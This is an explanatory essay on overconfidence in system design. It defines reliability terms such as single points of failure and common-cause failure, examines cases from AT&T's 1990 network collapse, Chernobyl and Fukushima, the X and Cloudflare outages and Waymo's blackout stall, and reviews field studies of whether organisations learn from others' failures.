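# Overconfidence in system architecture: why designs thought unable to fail do fail

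## What it means to believe a design cannot fail

Overconfidence in system architecture occurs when people who build or run a technical system trust its design to prevent serious failure more than they should. The subject belongs partly to reliability engineering, which studies how systems break and how to keep them working when parts break, and partly to research on how organisations learn from accidents. Examples come from telephone networks, nuclear reactors, web services and, more recently, AI systems. In one form that recurs in accounts of engineering disasters, a team sees a competitor's system fail, finds a flaw in the competitor's design that its own design lacks, concludes that its own system is safe, and later suffers a failure it had not looked for.

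Finding out whether that sequence is common or merely memorable takes evidence, as well as some vocabulary to ask the question properly. Engineers already have most of the words, though they do not always agree on them. A small invented web site can show what each one means.

### Three servers and a load balancer

Suppose a firm runs its site on three servers, the computers that answer visitors' requests. A load balancer, another machine, receives every request and passes it to one of the three. The servers all run the same software, and each can answer 100 requests a second. On an ordinary day the site receives 180 requests a second, so each server handles 60.

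The site's *architecture* is its parts, what each one does and how they connect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a system's structure in much the same way, and adds that every component is itself a system with components of its own. Whether a failure has occurred therefore depends on which system is meant. When one server crashes, that server has failed, but the site has not, provided the balancer detects the crash and sends visitors to the other two. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) states the general rule that a part's failure is only a fault, a defect that may or may not do harm, in the larger system around it.

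A *failure mode* is one way a system can stop doing its job. An online store, for example, could become unreachable, respond so slowly that visitors leave, or show one customer another customer's order. A team that checks only whether the site is reachable has a narrower idea of failure than its customers do.

The load balancer is a *single point of failure*, a part whose failure alone stops the whole system. If it fails, the three healthy servers behind it receive no requests. Saltzer and Kaashoek illustrate the idea with a story about the Polish town of Radin. When each house had its own kerosene lamp, a lamp that ran out of fuel left only that house dark. Then the town bought a generator, and on the evening it broke down, every house and street went dark at once.

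*Redundancy* means having more than one part able to do the same job, so that one may fail. Three servers sharing 180 requests a second are redundant, because if one fails, the other two can handle 90 each. If traffic grows to 240, each server handles 80, which is comfortably under its limit, and every visitor still gets an answer. But losing one server would now leave the others with 120 each, which is more than either can handle. The site no longer has a spare, even though its architecture diagram still shows the same three servers.

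Redundant parts can also fail together for one shared reason, which is called a *common-cause failure*. An exercise in Saltzer and Kaashoek has a student run one long calculation on thirty identical computers and take the majority answer. The majority is still right if cosmic rays corrupt twelve of the machines, but a bug in the program makes all thirty return the same wrong answer. The firm's three servers also share their software, as did the telephone switches whose common defect brought down AT&T's long-distance network in 1990. Multiplying the parts' small failure probabilities together makes redundancy look powerful, but that calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently. Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that without independence, replication may waste money while "producing a false complacency". They cite Northwest Airlines, which in 2000 lost both the main and the backup links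 to its flight-dispatch computers. The telephone company had run both links through one conduit, and a contractor bored through it.

A *latent defect* is a fault already present in a system that has no effect until particular conditions arise. For example, server software that crashes on 29 February can pass every test for years. The *trigger* is the event that starts the failure, in this case the start of that day. A load spike or a correct configuration change can also be a trigger, so a trigger need not be a fault. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the defects left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers often cannot reproduce them afterwards. Such defects can survive extensive, careful testing.

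Some failures grow after they start. If one server dies on the busy day with 240 requests a second, the remaining two slow down. Impatient visitors press reload, which adds requests and slows the servers further, so more visitors press reload. This is a *feedback loop*, a chain of effects that returns to its start, and here it makes the slowdown worse.

The last term, *emergent behaviour*, is the most disputed. The computer scientist Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses it for behaviour that is hard to predict from that of the components. By that definition, the same outage could be emergent for a novice and obvious to an expert. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, asks whether such failures are emergent or "just unexpected". He thinks probably the latter, but allows that treating them as a separate kind may help in complicated enough settings. Engineers can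 check for emergent behaviour if it is defined as behaviour of the whole that no part shows when tested alone. Suppose the balancer sends each new request to whichever server has the fewest in progress, a common and sensible rule. One server's disk fills up, and the server starts answering every request instantly with an error page. It then nearly always has the fewest requests in progress, so the balancer sends it most of the traffic. Most visitors get errors while two healthy servers stand almost idle. When tested alone, the faulty server spoils only the requests it receives and the balancer applies its rule correctly, so the outage comes from connecting them.

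### What people mean by "cannot fail"

No system is literally unable to fail. Avižienis and colleagues say that availability, reliability and safety are matters of degree and probability, because some faults are unavoidable. A careful engineer who says a design cannot fail means that it will not fail under certain conditions. For example, "the site survives the loss of any one server" is true as long as the load stays under 200 requests a second, the balancer is working and detects the failed server, and the cause of the failure does not also apply to the other servers. The claim turns into "cannot fail" when people repeat it and forget these conditions. Saltzer and Kaashoek advise designers to write such assumptions down, and they describe unexpected failures as cases that the assumptions left out or that violated them.

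Adding protection changes the conditions but does not remove them. The firm can eliminate its single point of failure by buying a second load balancer to take over if the first one dies. But the takeover mechanism can fail to act, or can act when it should not and leave two balancers competing for the same traffic. Saltzer and Kaashoek use a backup generator at MIT to show that equipment meant to hide a failure can cause a bigger one. A routine test of the generator sent a power surge into the computer room's battery supply, a part there smouldered, and the smoke alarm shut the whole room down.

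Protection against faults also hides the evidence that would correct the belief. In the early 1970s, designers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built a computer whose memory repaired its own errors. They never saw an error reported, so they used the same chips in their next machine and left out the repair circuits. It ran well for months, until a new text editor used the memory in unfamiliar patterns and many errors appeared. When the designers went back to the older machine, they found that its chips had been failing occasionally all along, but its software had not logged the errors that the circuits corrected.

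It also matters who claims that a design cannot fail. An advertisement promises reliability because reliability sells, so it mainly shows what the seller thinks buyers want. An executive's public remark may reflect a briefing from the engineers or a wish to calm customers. The best evidence of what the engineers believed is what they wrote to each other before the failure and what they chose to test.

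Experts can sound much more confident in public than they do in private. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, a study of how experts defended nuclear risk assessment after the 2011 meltdowns in Japan, finds that nuclear engineers discuss the limits of their calculations much more among themselves than with the public or policymakers. He quotes a 2004 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that advises its staff to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee". A confident statement from an official who follows that advice is poor evidence that engineers are confident. Even a signed article by a senior official may express only that official's view. In 1983 Semenov, who headed nuclear energy and safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote about the Soviet RBMK reactor in the agency's bulletin and, by Downer's account, judged that its design made a meltdown like the one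 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania "practically impossible". According to a note on the article, this was a personal view and not the position of the agency or of the USSR.

Still, public claims can affect what happens inside a firm. If managers believe the firm's own marketing, they may refuse engineers time for a test that the engineers think necessary. The organisation then behaves overconfidently even though its engineers are not overconfident.

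### The pattern as four links

Suppose now that a rival of the invented firm sells the same goods from a single server. The server's disk dies and the rival is offline for a day. The firm's engineers read about it, remark that they have three servers, and put off a planned rehearsal of a total outage. On 29 February all three servers crash at midnight. The story has four links, and each could be true or false whatever the others are:

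1. A team sees a rival's system fail.
2. It puts the failure down to a difference between the rival's design and its own.
3. It therefore looks less hard at its own system.
4. Its own system then fails by a route it had not examined.

Attributing the rival's failure to a difference can be reasonable. The firm does have three servers, and a dead disk would not have stopped it. In *Distancing Through Differencing*, the safety researchers Cook and Woods named the faulty version of this reasoning, in which people discount someone else's accident by focusing on how the others differ from themselves. They present it as an obstacle to learning even in very high-quality organisations, so it does not imply that a team is careless. Downer describes a similar argument, the "relevance defense", which holds that one failed assessment has no bearing on the rest because, for example, the reactor was an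 old model or the regulator was Japanese. He accepts that such differences can be real, but points out that the Fukushima reactors were an American design still in use at 23 American plants, which makes "it was a Japanese problem" hard to sustain. Downer separates this defence from others that need no difference in design, such as blaming operators who broke the rules or announcing that experts have since found and fixed the error. A team that blames a rival's outage on bad staff work is making a similar argument to these, which does not show confidence in architecture.

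The main difficulty is showing that a team looked less hard for flaws because of what it concluded about a rival, which requires some idea of what the team would have done otherwise. The firm might have put off its rehearsal anyway, for lack of money or out of habit. A team might also dismiss the rival's failure in conversation but still test as thoroughly as before.

In hindsight, almost any route to a failure looks neglected, so the claim that nobody had examined it needs support from records made before the failure. Systems also often fail by unexamined routes when no rival system has failed first. A surprising outage alone is therefore no evidence that the team was falsely reassured by someone else's outage.

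### Ruling out one failure and ruling out failure

When this pattern involves an error, the error is moving from "This failure cannot happen here" to "No failure of this size can happen here." A difference in design can make the first claim true because it concerns only one failure mode, but the second covers every mode that could do as much damage, including those nobody has thought of. To justify the second claim, a team would need a complete list of the ways its system can fail, and Saltzer and Kaashoek consider it difficult or impossible to anticipate them all.

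Semenov's judgement about the RBMK is an example of the narrow claim. Three years later an RBMK at Chernobyl exploded, and Downer treats the accident as disproving that judgement. Strictly, it disproved a broader claim. At Three Mile Island the core lost its cooling water and partly melted, whereas at Chernobyl a runaway surge of power blew the reactor apart. Even if an RBMK was safe from an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, that was no reason to think it safe from every disaster as large or larger.

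The same gap can appear without a rival, when designers protect a system against a list of threats. Telehouse, a London building full of telecommunications equipment, offered protection against "fire, flooding, bombs, and sabotage". It had two separate connections to the national grid, a room of batteries and two diesel generators. In May 1997, as Saltzer and Kaashoek recount, someone pulled the wrong switch and every computer in the building lost power. The backup supply did not start because its designers had set it to start when the outside supply failed, and the sensors correctly detected that the outside supply was still working.

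A design difference can still offer some reassurance. If dead disks cause a large share of the outages at single-server sites, a firm with three servers has removed that share of its risk. But the firm still faces the other causes of outages, along with any that its design added. For example, the load balancer that protects it from a dead server can itself fail, a risk its single-server rival didn't have.

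Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Case histories can follow one team through all four, but writers usually choose cases that ended badly and seldom cover teams that dismissed a rival's failure and came to no harm. Field studies that compare many firms can show whether a competitor's failure makes the others more or less careful, but rarely what anyone inside them was thinking. Experiments can measure how far engineers' confidence exceeds their accuracy. They can also test whether designs that differ on paper fail independently, which must be true for the difference to justify any comfort. Mathematics and models can establish that an unexamined route to failure exists and explain how a small trigger becomes a large outage, but they can't show what anyone believed. When operators publish post-incident reports explaining what failed and why, they usually identify the route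 but seldom mention a rival. Engineers can find such a route before it causes an outage by using fault injection, which means deliberately breaking or slowing parts of a system to see how the rest responds. The slackening of attention is the hardest link to observe because it consists largely of tests that nobody ran.

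## Case histories of builders who dismissed a rival's failures

In each of these four cases, from telephones, nuclear power, social media and driverless taxis, someone publicly claimed that a system was better than competing systems, or safe from a failure that had just struck one of them. Some cases fit the pattern better than others. AT&T had no rival's breakdown to dismiss when its network collapsed, and Tesla's taxis have not so far suffered the failure that the company's chief executive said they had avoided.

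### AT&T's long-distance network, 1990

By the end of the 1980s, AT&T had made reliability the "cornerstone" of its effort to win back long-distance customers from two smaller companies, MCI and US Sprint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown*. AT&T still carried about two-thirds of the country's long-distance calls, through 114 large computerised switches.

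On the afternoon of Monday 15 January 1990 the switches began shutting down one after another, and for nine hours about half of the calls on the network failed to go through. The fault lay in software that AT&T had loaded into every switch in December. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, relayed the explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, had given to a trade magazine. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper based on books and press coverage, adds some detail about the code. Together they give this sequence:

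1. Equipment attached to the New York switch developed an internal fault. The switch stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and it sent every switch linked to it a message that it was accepting no more traffic.
2. The New York switch recovered and began sending out calls again. Under the old software it would also have sent a message announcing its recovery, and its neighbours would have double-checked. The new software dropped that step to save time. A neighbour now took the first call from New York as the sign that New York was back, and started updating its records.
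3. In some cases a second call from New York arrived before the neighbour had finished updating. Burke puts the gap between the two messages at under ten milliseconds. The neighbour's software mishandled the second message and overwrote data that it needed.
4. The neighbour's error checks detected the damage and shut its processor down so that the trouble would not spread. A backup processor took over, received another closely spaced pair of messages, and shut down too.
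5. The neighbour reset itself, came back into service and began sending out its own calls. It was now doing to the switches around it what New York had done to it.

The original problem in New York lasted only seconds. The outage continued because each recovery produced a burst of calls that could knock out more switches, including ones that had already recovered. The engineers ended it by reducing the number of messages on the network the switches used to signal each other, which gave the switches time to finish resetting.

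Burke traces the mishandled message to a single misplaced command in the program. If the second message came too early, the command made the program skip the step that processed the message and noted where its details were stored. The program then used those details anyway and overwrote other data. A hacker called some reporters and claimed to have been inside the New York switch at the time, but Neumann notes that AT&T had reproduced the failure on test equipment, which makes the company's explanation much more credible.

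AT&T's engineers had expected switches to fail. Each call had up to 14 possible routes, no single switch could bring down the network, and the switches constantly monitored one another so that they could isolate any that malfunctioned. These measures protect callers when a broken switch has working neighbours, but in January 1990 every neighbour had the same software defect, and a recovering switch sent out the input that triggered it. Adding switches that ran the same program, or routes between them, would not have helped.

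AT&T's network was probably very good, although Sprint and MCI had not had a comparable breakdown. Burke calls the collapse one of the few problems ever to affect AT&T's network so severely, and an analyst who followed software companies told the Los Angeles Times that AT&T's programmers were among the most experienced and skilful in the business. Their skill did not protect the network from faults in its own improvements. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, said the fault appeared to be in a new backup feature meant to make the whole network more reliable.

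The MCI and Sprint networks were the only remaining backup that did not share the defect, and callers could reach them by dialling an access number. For the first hours of the collapse, AT&T's operators refused to give those numbers out, and Allen admitted that this had made things worse.

The case is weaker evidence of overconfidence among engineers than its reputation suggests. The boast came from the advertising. The engineers had designed the network on the assumption that its parts would fail, and they had tested the new software, which then ran without trouble through the busy Christmas season. They wrongly assumed that the parts would not all fail together. They also had no rival's disaster to explain away. Sprint did, but its director of corporate relations, Michael Furtney, declined to take advantage of it, saying "you can never tell what might happen to any of the components".

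### Chernobyl, Vienna and Fukushima

In the last week of August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl explosion, about 500 experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna to examine the accident. The Western experts left convinced "that it could never happen in their own countries", according to *Western experts rule out N-accident* (1986), a Reuters dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Pierre Tanguy, head of nuclear safety at the French electricity company, was more careful. He said the lessons were specific to the Chernobyl type of reactor but improved general knowledge of phenomena that matter for the safety of all nuclear plants.

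The Western case rested on real differences in design. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons and keep a chain reaction going. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily, so something has to slow them down. In most Western power reactors, the cooling water does this. If the water boils away, fewer neutrons slow down and the reaction weakens by itself. In the Soviet RBMK, blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons, while the water mainly carried off heat and absorbed some neutrons. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons but the graphite kept slowing them, so the reaction could speed up, make more heat and boil more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a bubble of steam. The RBMK also lacked a containment, the strong sealed building that surrounds most Western reactors and is meant to hold in radioactive material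 if the core breaks open.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western spokesmen also found reassurance in the Soviet delegation's claim that only flagrant rule-breaking by the operators could have turned the design's weaknesses into a disaster. But a later Soviet investigation, led by the former Chernobyl chief engineer Nikolai Steinberg, found that the power surge began after the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. A design error in the control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction as the rods went in. This, combined with the void effect, destroyed the reactor. The international agency's safety advisers revised their report and acknowledged that several of the accusations against the operators were false, and some of the rules they had supposedly broken did not exist until after the accident.

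For several years the West had a partly wrong explanation of its rival's failure, and the wrong part was comforting. A plant manager who believes that reckless operators caused Chernobyl will check on the operators, while one who knows that a safety device set off the explosion would naturally check whether any safety device at home could do harm under unusual conditions, a question that applies to every type of reactor. Not everyone in the West accepted the Soviet account, though. Steinberg says that foreign specialists had done their own calculations and concluded that the account given in Vienna contained falsehoods.

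Twenty-five years later, on 11 March 2011, a very large earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down automatically, stopping the chain reaction, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, so the plant still needed power to cool it. The backup diesel generators started, but less than an hour later the tsunami came over the sea defences and flooded most of them, along with the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Without cooling, three reactor cores overheated and melted, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the buildings. The plant had plenty of generators, but a single flood could disable many of them because they stood low down in the same buildings near the sea.

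The differences that the experts cited in Vienna were real, and they limited the accident at Fukushima. No reactor there had a runaway chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl, and the containments, although damaged, helped to keep the release of radioactivity well below Chernobyl's. But a stable chain reaction does not protect a plant that cannot cool its fuel after the reaction has stopped. The experts had good reason to say that a Western reactor would not fail in the way the RBMK did, but their argument did not show that it would not melt down. They already had evidence that it could from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

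It is hard to say how many of them believed that Western reactors were safe from every nuclear accident. The text of the Reuters dispatch mostly keeps to the narrower claim that an accident *like* Chernobyl could not be repeated in Western reactors. The headline says that Western experts "rule out N-accident", which covers every nuclear accident. A newspaper editor broadened the claim, and some readers will have believed the broader version.

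The Vienna meeting is even harder to connect to Fukushima's sea wall. The plant's owner was a Japanese company, a quarter of a century had passed, and a meeting about graphite and steam would not have covered floods, however alarmed the participants were. Showing that complacency about Chernobyl weakened Japan's flood defences would require records of a flood study that engineers proposed and managers refused for that reason.

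Overconfidence also explains less of the Soviet case than it first seems to. Semenov's article, with its reassuring view of the RBMK, appeared in 1983. In May of that year Samoylov (1983), a KGB lieutenant colonel, reported that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants, all of which used RBMKs, were "the most dangerous" and could have "alarming consequences". In public, though, *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, a Soviet interview from before the accident, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". According to Steinberg, the designers knew about the void effect before they started the first RBMK, and it first appeared in operation at Leningrad in 1975. He blames their inaction mainly on money. The country needed reactors quickly, and its factories could make RBMK parts more easily than the large steel vessels that the alternative design required. He also says the ministry in charge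 was so free of outside criticism that it became arrogant, but leaving a known, dangerous flaw in place is a different problem from failing to look for one.

Both countries seem to have learned most from their own accidents. Fred Bernthal of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission visited Soviet plants the following winter and said afterwards that the Soviets were going through what the Americans had gone through after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (TMI). "We were chastened by TMI," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*.

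### X and the Amazon outage, 2025

On 20 October 2025 a large part of Amazon Web Services, which rents computers and storage to other companies, failed for several hours. The failure disrupted Snapchat, Duolingo and the messaging service Signal. Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, posted "X works". He said X did not rely on Amazon for its core systems (Waweru, 2025, *Elon Musk Mocks Global AWS Outage as X Remains Unaffected*). He also wrote that he no longer trusted Signal, and promoted X's own message service as an alternative free of Amazon (Storyboard18, 2025, *As global AWS outage disrupted major platforms*).

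X went down 29 days later. This time the failure was at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery. A configuration file had grown too large and crashed the software that handled traffic. Axios' *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites* (2025) lists X among the sites that stopped working, along with ChatGPT, Spotify and Axios itself. DownDetector, which tracks outages, was also down. Most of the trouble lasted about three hours.

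The difference Musk had boasted of was at least partly real. X had moved much of its data and computing out of rented clouds in 2023, which its engineers said cut its monthly cloud bill by 60 percent, according to Techzine's *X slashes its bills with on-prem adoption*. X was still paying the other 40 percent, so it had not left the cloud altogether. But "X works" was true when Musk wrote it, because X stayed up that day while companies that depended on Amazon's Virginia data centres lost their service.

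Where X kept its servers mattered in the first outage but not in the next, because visitors had to pass through Cloudflare's network to reach them. Cloudflare was a single point of failure in front of X, like the load balancer in the invented web site.

Owning the machines also brings its own failures, as Musk knew from experience. In May 2025, five months before the Amazon outage, a fire at a data centre in Oregon was followed by days of trouble at X. "The failover redundancy should have worked, but did not," he wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk pledges return to '24/7' work at his firms*. Failover is the switch to backup equipment when the main equipment fails. Musk added that X needed "major operational improvements", as Baldassari (2025) also reported in *Musk vows to be ‘super focused’ on companies amid X outages*. Given these remarks, he probably did not think in October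 that X could not fail. He was more likely enjoying a rival's bad day and advertising a product.

Musk's remark about Signal was a worse argument than the one about X, because it treated a failure of availability as evidence of a failure of privacy. Signal's users could not send or receive messages for more than an hour, according to heise online's *No realistic alternative*. But whether people should trust a private messaging service depends mainly on whether outsiders can read the messages. Gizmodo (2025) pointed out that relying on Amazon's computers does not necessarily put them at risk, since Signal does not hold the keys needed to decode them. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, replied to Musk that experts trusted the service because they could examine it.

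There is no evidence that X's engineers relaxed because of Musk's post, and they had only four weeks in which to neglect anything. X would almost certainly have been using Cloudflare on 18 November even if he had posted nothing.

### Tesla, Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

Two months after the Amazon outage, Musk, who also runs Tesla, made a similar comparison about taxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Musk posted that Tesla's robotaxis were "unaffected" (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

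Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. For extra safety, a car would sometimes also request confirmation from a person at a remote centre before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but so many of them requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars sat waiting for an answer in streets that were already jammed.

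Early in the blackout the cars mostly coped, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but by evening their requests were overloading the remote centre. A single car that pauses for a few seconds to send a cautious request does no harm, and a test of that car at a dark intersection would probably have found nothing wrong. The failure required a great many cars to send requests at once to the same group of people, who could answer only so fast.

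The same overload blocked other ways of getting help. One passenger, whose car stopped a minute from his destination, tried customer support for about three minutes before he gave up and walked home. City dispatchers called Waymo's special line for emergency crews 31 times, and at least once emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 cars became inoperable. Waymo had quickly published the number of intersections its cars crossed, but it gave state regulators no count of stalled cars at a conference in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It conceded that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

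Musk's comparison of Tesla's cars with Waymo's was nearly worthless because each Tesla had a human driver. Tesla had no permit to run driverless cars in California, and its San Francisco service used a driver-assistance system that requires a person at the wheel at all times, as CBT News reported in *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions*. A driver can look around at a dark intersection and decide when to go, which is how the city's ordinary taxis got through too. The absence of stalled Teslas therefore doesn't show whether Tesla's software could have handled the intersections by itself.

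Waymo meanwhile gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively, and promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency crews. At a hearing in 2026, its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that the company could now send an instruction to the whole fleet in a widespread outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

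The change removes the queue by no longer sending the question to remote staff, which also removes a human check that Waymo once thought worth having. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the staff caught mistakes, and Waymo's account of the blackout gives no figure for that.

Waymo's later troubles in 2026 had other causes. Over the Fourth of July, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck in flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo suspended service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo apparently learned from this failure, because the following week it stopped offering rides in the Bay Area before more forecast storms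 arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

Tesla has had no such public breakdown, with a fleet coming to a halt across a city, but its year was disappointing, mainly because the service stayed small. In July 2025 Musk predicted that it would probably reach about half the US population by the end of that year. In June 2026 the whole fleet consisted of 59 cars in three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Lambert (2026) recounted in *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* that riders in Texas complained of botched pickups and drop-offs, including one who ended up three miles from his destination.

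They don't vindicate Musk's post either, because Tesla's cars have had little chance to fail in the same way. By July 2026 Tesla's paying customers had travelled 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car, while Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles, nearly 600 times as many, by the end of March, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Blackouts that darken a third of a large city are rare, and a fleet of 59 cars is unlikely to have met one. Even if it had, it would have been too small to produce the kind of queue that stopped Waymo's cars, and Waymo's own checks worked when its fleet was small.

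Before Tesla's first launch in Austin in 2025, Musk described its technology as "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's practice of preparing for one city at a time. A larger fleet could test that claim. By July 2026, his executives were explaining to investors how conditions varied from city to city.

### Stories picked for their endings

Set beside the four links of the pattern, the cases have a gap in the same place.

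| Who made the claim | Saw a rival fail? | Credited its own design? | Evidence that it then looked less hard | Failed later by another route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | No | Yes, in general terms | None | Yes, through software common to all its switches |
| Western nuclear experts | Yes, at Chernobyl | Yes, with good reason | None | Yes, at Fukushima, after 25 years |
| Musk, for X | Yes, at Amazon | Yes, with some reason | None | Yes, through Cloudflare, after 29 days |
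| Musk, for Tesla | Yes, at Waymo | By implication | None | Nothing comparable by late 2026 |

Without the link in the fourth column, a boast and a later failure are just two events in order.

Adding more cases like these would not fill the gap, because such cases are found by looking for companies that had disasters. Suppose 200 companies each watch a rival fail. A hundred dismiss the failure and a hundred take it seriously, and over the next ten years 30 companies in each group have a disaster of their own. Dismissing the rival's failure made no difference. To discover this, an author would have to count how many companies in each group had a disaster and how many did not. An author who looks only for dismissive companies that had disasters will find 30, which is enough for a book, and will miss the other 70.

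Those 70 are almost impossible to find, because nobody reports that a telephone company advertised its reliability and then had an uneventful year. Journalists mentioned AT&T's advertising in January 1990 because the network had just collapsed. Burke remarks that the collapse stands out for its rarity, but there is no comparable literature on the years when AT&T's network was as reliable as advertised. Of the four cases, only Tesla's boast has had no matching failure, and it is on record mostly because whatever Musk posts becomes news.

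Such stories also have no time limit for the second failure. It took a month for X and a quarter of a century for nuclear power, and a storyteller can use both. Nearly all large systems have a serious failure if they run long enough, so without a time limit nearly every boast will eventually look foolish. X had bad outages in May and November 2025, and for a service that fails that often, an outage within a few weeks of any given post by its owner is not much of a coincidence.

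A storyteller can also choose how broadly to read the original claim. Fukushima proved the experts in Vienna wrong if they meant that no Western design would ever have a catastrophic accident, but not if they meant only that no Western reactor would ever explode in a runaway surge of power. People usually settle on a reading after they know what happened, and the one in which somebody was wrong makes a better story.

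A single case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. The collapse of AT&T's network showed that 114 switches with many routes between them could still fail because of a fault in one line of code. Cases also give engineers specific things to look for, such as a recovery procedure that floods its neighbours or a help desk that every car calls at once. But they cannot show how often companies that see a competitor fail become careless, or how often they become more careful. That takes data on many companies, chosen without regard to which of them later had an accident.

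## Field studies of whether firms learn from others' failures

The phrase *distancing through differencing* comes from a study of a factory fire, which Cook and Woods investigated as outside consultants. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Dekker and colleagues, 2010) gives the full account. The US factory belonged to a company that made high-technology products and had an excellent safety record. During maintenance on a processing machine, a flammable chemical caught fire. Safety systems detected the fire, cut off the chemical supply and put the fire out. Nobody was hurt and the fire damaged only that machine, though it may have cost the company more than a million dollars.

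When investigators searched the company's files, they found that a very similar fire had occurred earlier the same year at one of its plants in another country. The formal report on that fire had been slow and incomplete, but the American staff had heard about the fire informally as soon as it happened and had reviewed it. They noted that the other plant was abroad, used a slightly different model of the machine, and had different safety systems for containing fires. They decided that such a fire "couldn't happen here" and did not start a wider review of their own hazards. Workers on the factory floor thought their foreign colleagues must be less skilled, less motivated and less careful.

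This is distancing through differencing. Woods and colleagues add that the differences can be real or imagined, and can lie in the place, the people, the organisation or the circumstances. Distancing happened again after the American fire, when workers on other shifts in the same plant blamed the fire on the poor skills of the shift that had it, although one of the workers involved was among the better skilled.

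The company's past success made the danger easier to dismiss. Fires with this chemical had once been fairly common, but better equipment and procedures had made them so rare that many operators had never seen one. Most of the people who remembered them had become managers and no longer worked near the machines. After the second fire, the company recommended, among other things, circulating incident reports faster. Faster reports would not have helped, because the staff had known about the first fire and decided it was irrelevant.

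This case is better evidence for the third link of the pattern, that a team looks less hard at its own system, than the histories of AT&T, X or Tesla. The staff knew about a failure elsewhere, dismissed it because of differences, and did no wider review. But the company called in Cook and Woods because it had already had two fires, so this case too was selected because it ended in failure. The failure elsewhere was also at a sister plant rather than a rival, and some of the differences that reassured the staff were between people rather than designs.

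Software engineers can recognise themselves in a stranger's failure when they hear about it from the people involved. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a workshop at which teams presented their own outages to one another. After every presentation, the responses included "oh, I can see how that could happen" or "that has happened here". This is weaker evidence of how engineers normally react, since people who attend a workshop on shared failures have come looking for similarities.

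### Counting failures across many organisations

To find out what usually happens, researchers collect the record of a whole industry or profession and count the failures and successes that came before each new attempt. They then use a statistical model to estimate whether those counts predict its outcome. If attempts go better after more failures, the researchers conclude that people learned from the failures.

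In *Failing to learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai applied this method to organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. The organisations also forgot the lessons of success sooner, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). One likely reason is that a disaster prompts a thorough investigation. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews (strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*). Few organisations would put that much effort into studying a successful launch or another organisation's accident.

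Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) measured commercial airlines' accidents and lesser incidents per 100,000 departures and compared each airline's rate with its earlier accidents and its age. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that organisations learn from failure.

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) is the study that deals most directly with other people's failures. It examined 6,516 operations that 71 surgeons performed in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009. The operation was a new kind of heart bypass in which the surgeon works on the beating heart. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, and "others" meant the other heart surgeons at the same hospital. The model adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and improvements over time.

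The size of each effect is easiest to see as a change in the odds that a surgeon's next patient would die:

| Each earlier case | Change in the odds of death for the next patient |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's own failure | About 19% higher |
| Surgeon's own success | About 0.7% lower |
| Colleague's failure | About 3.5% lower |
| Colleague's success | No measurable change |

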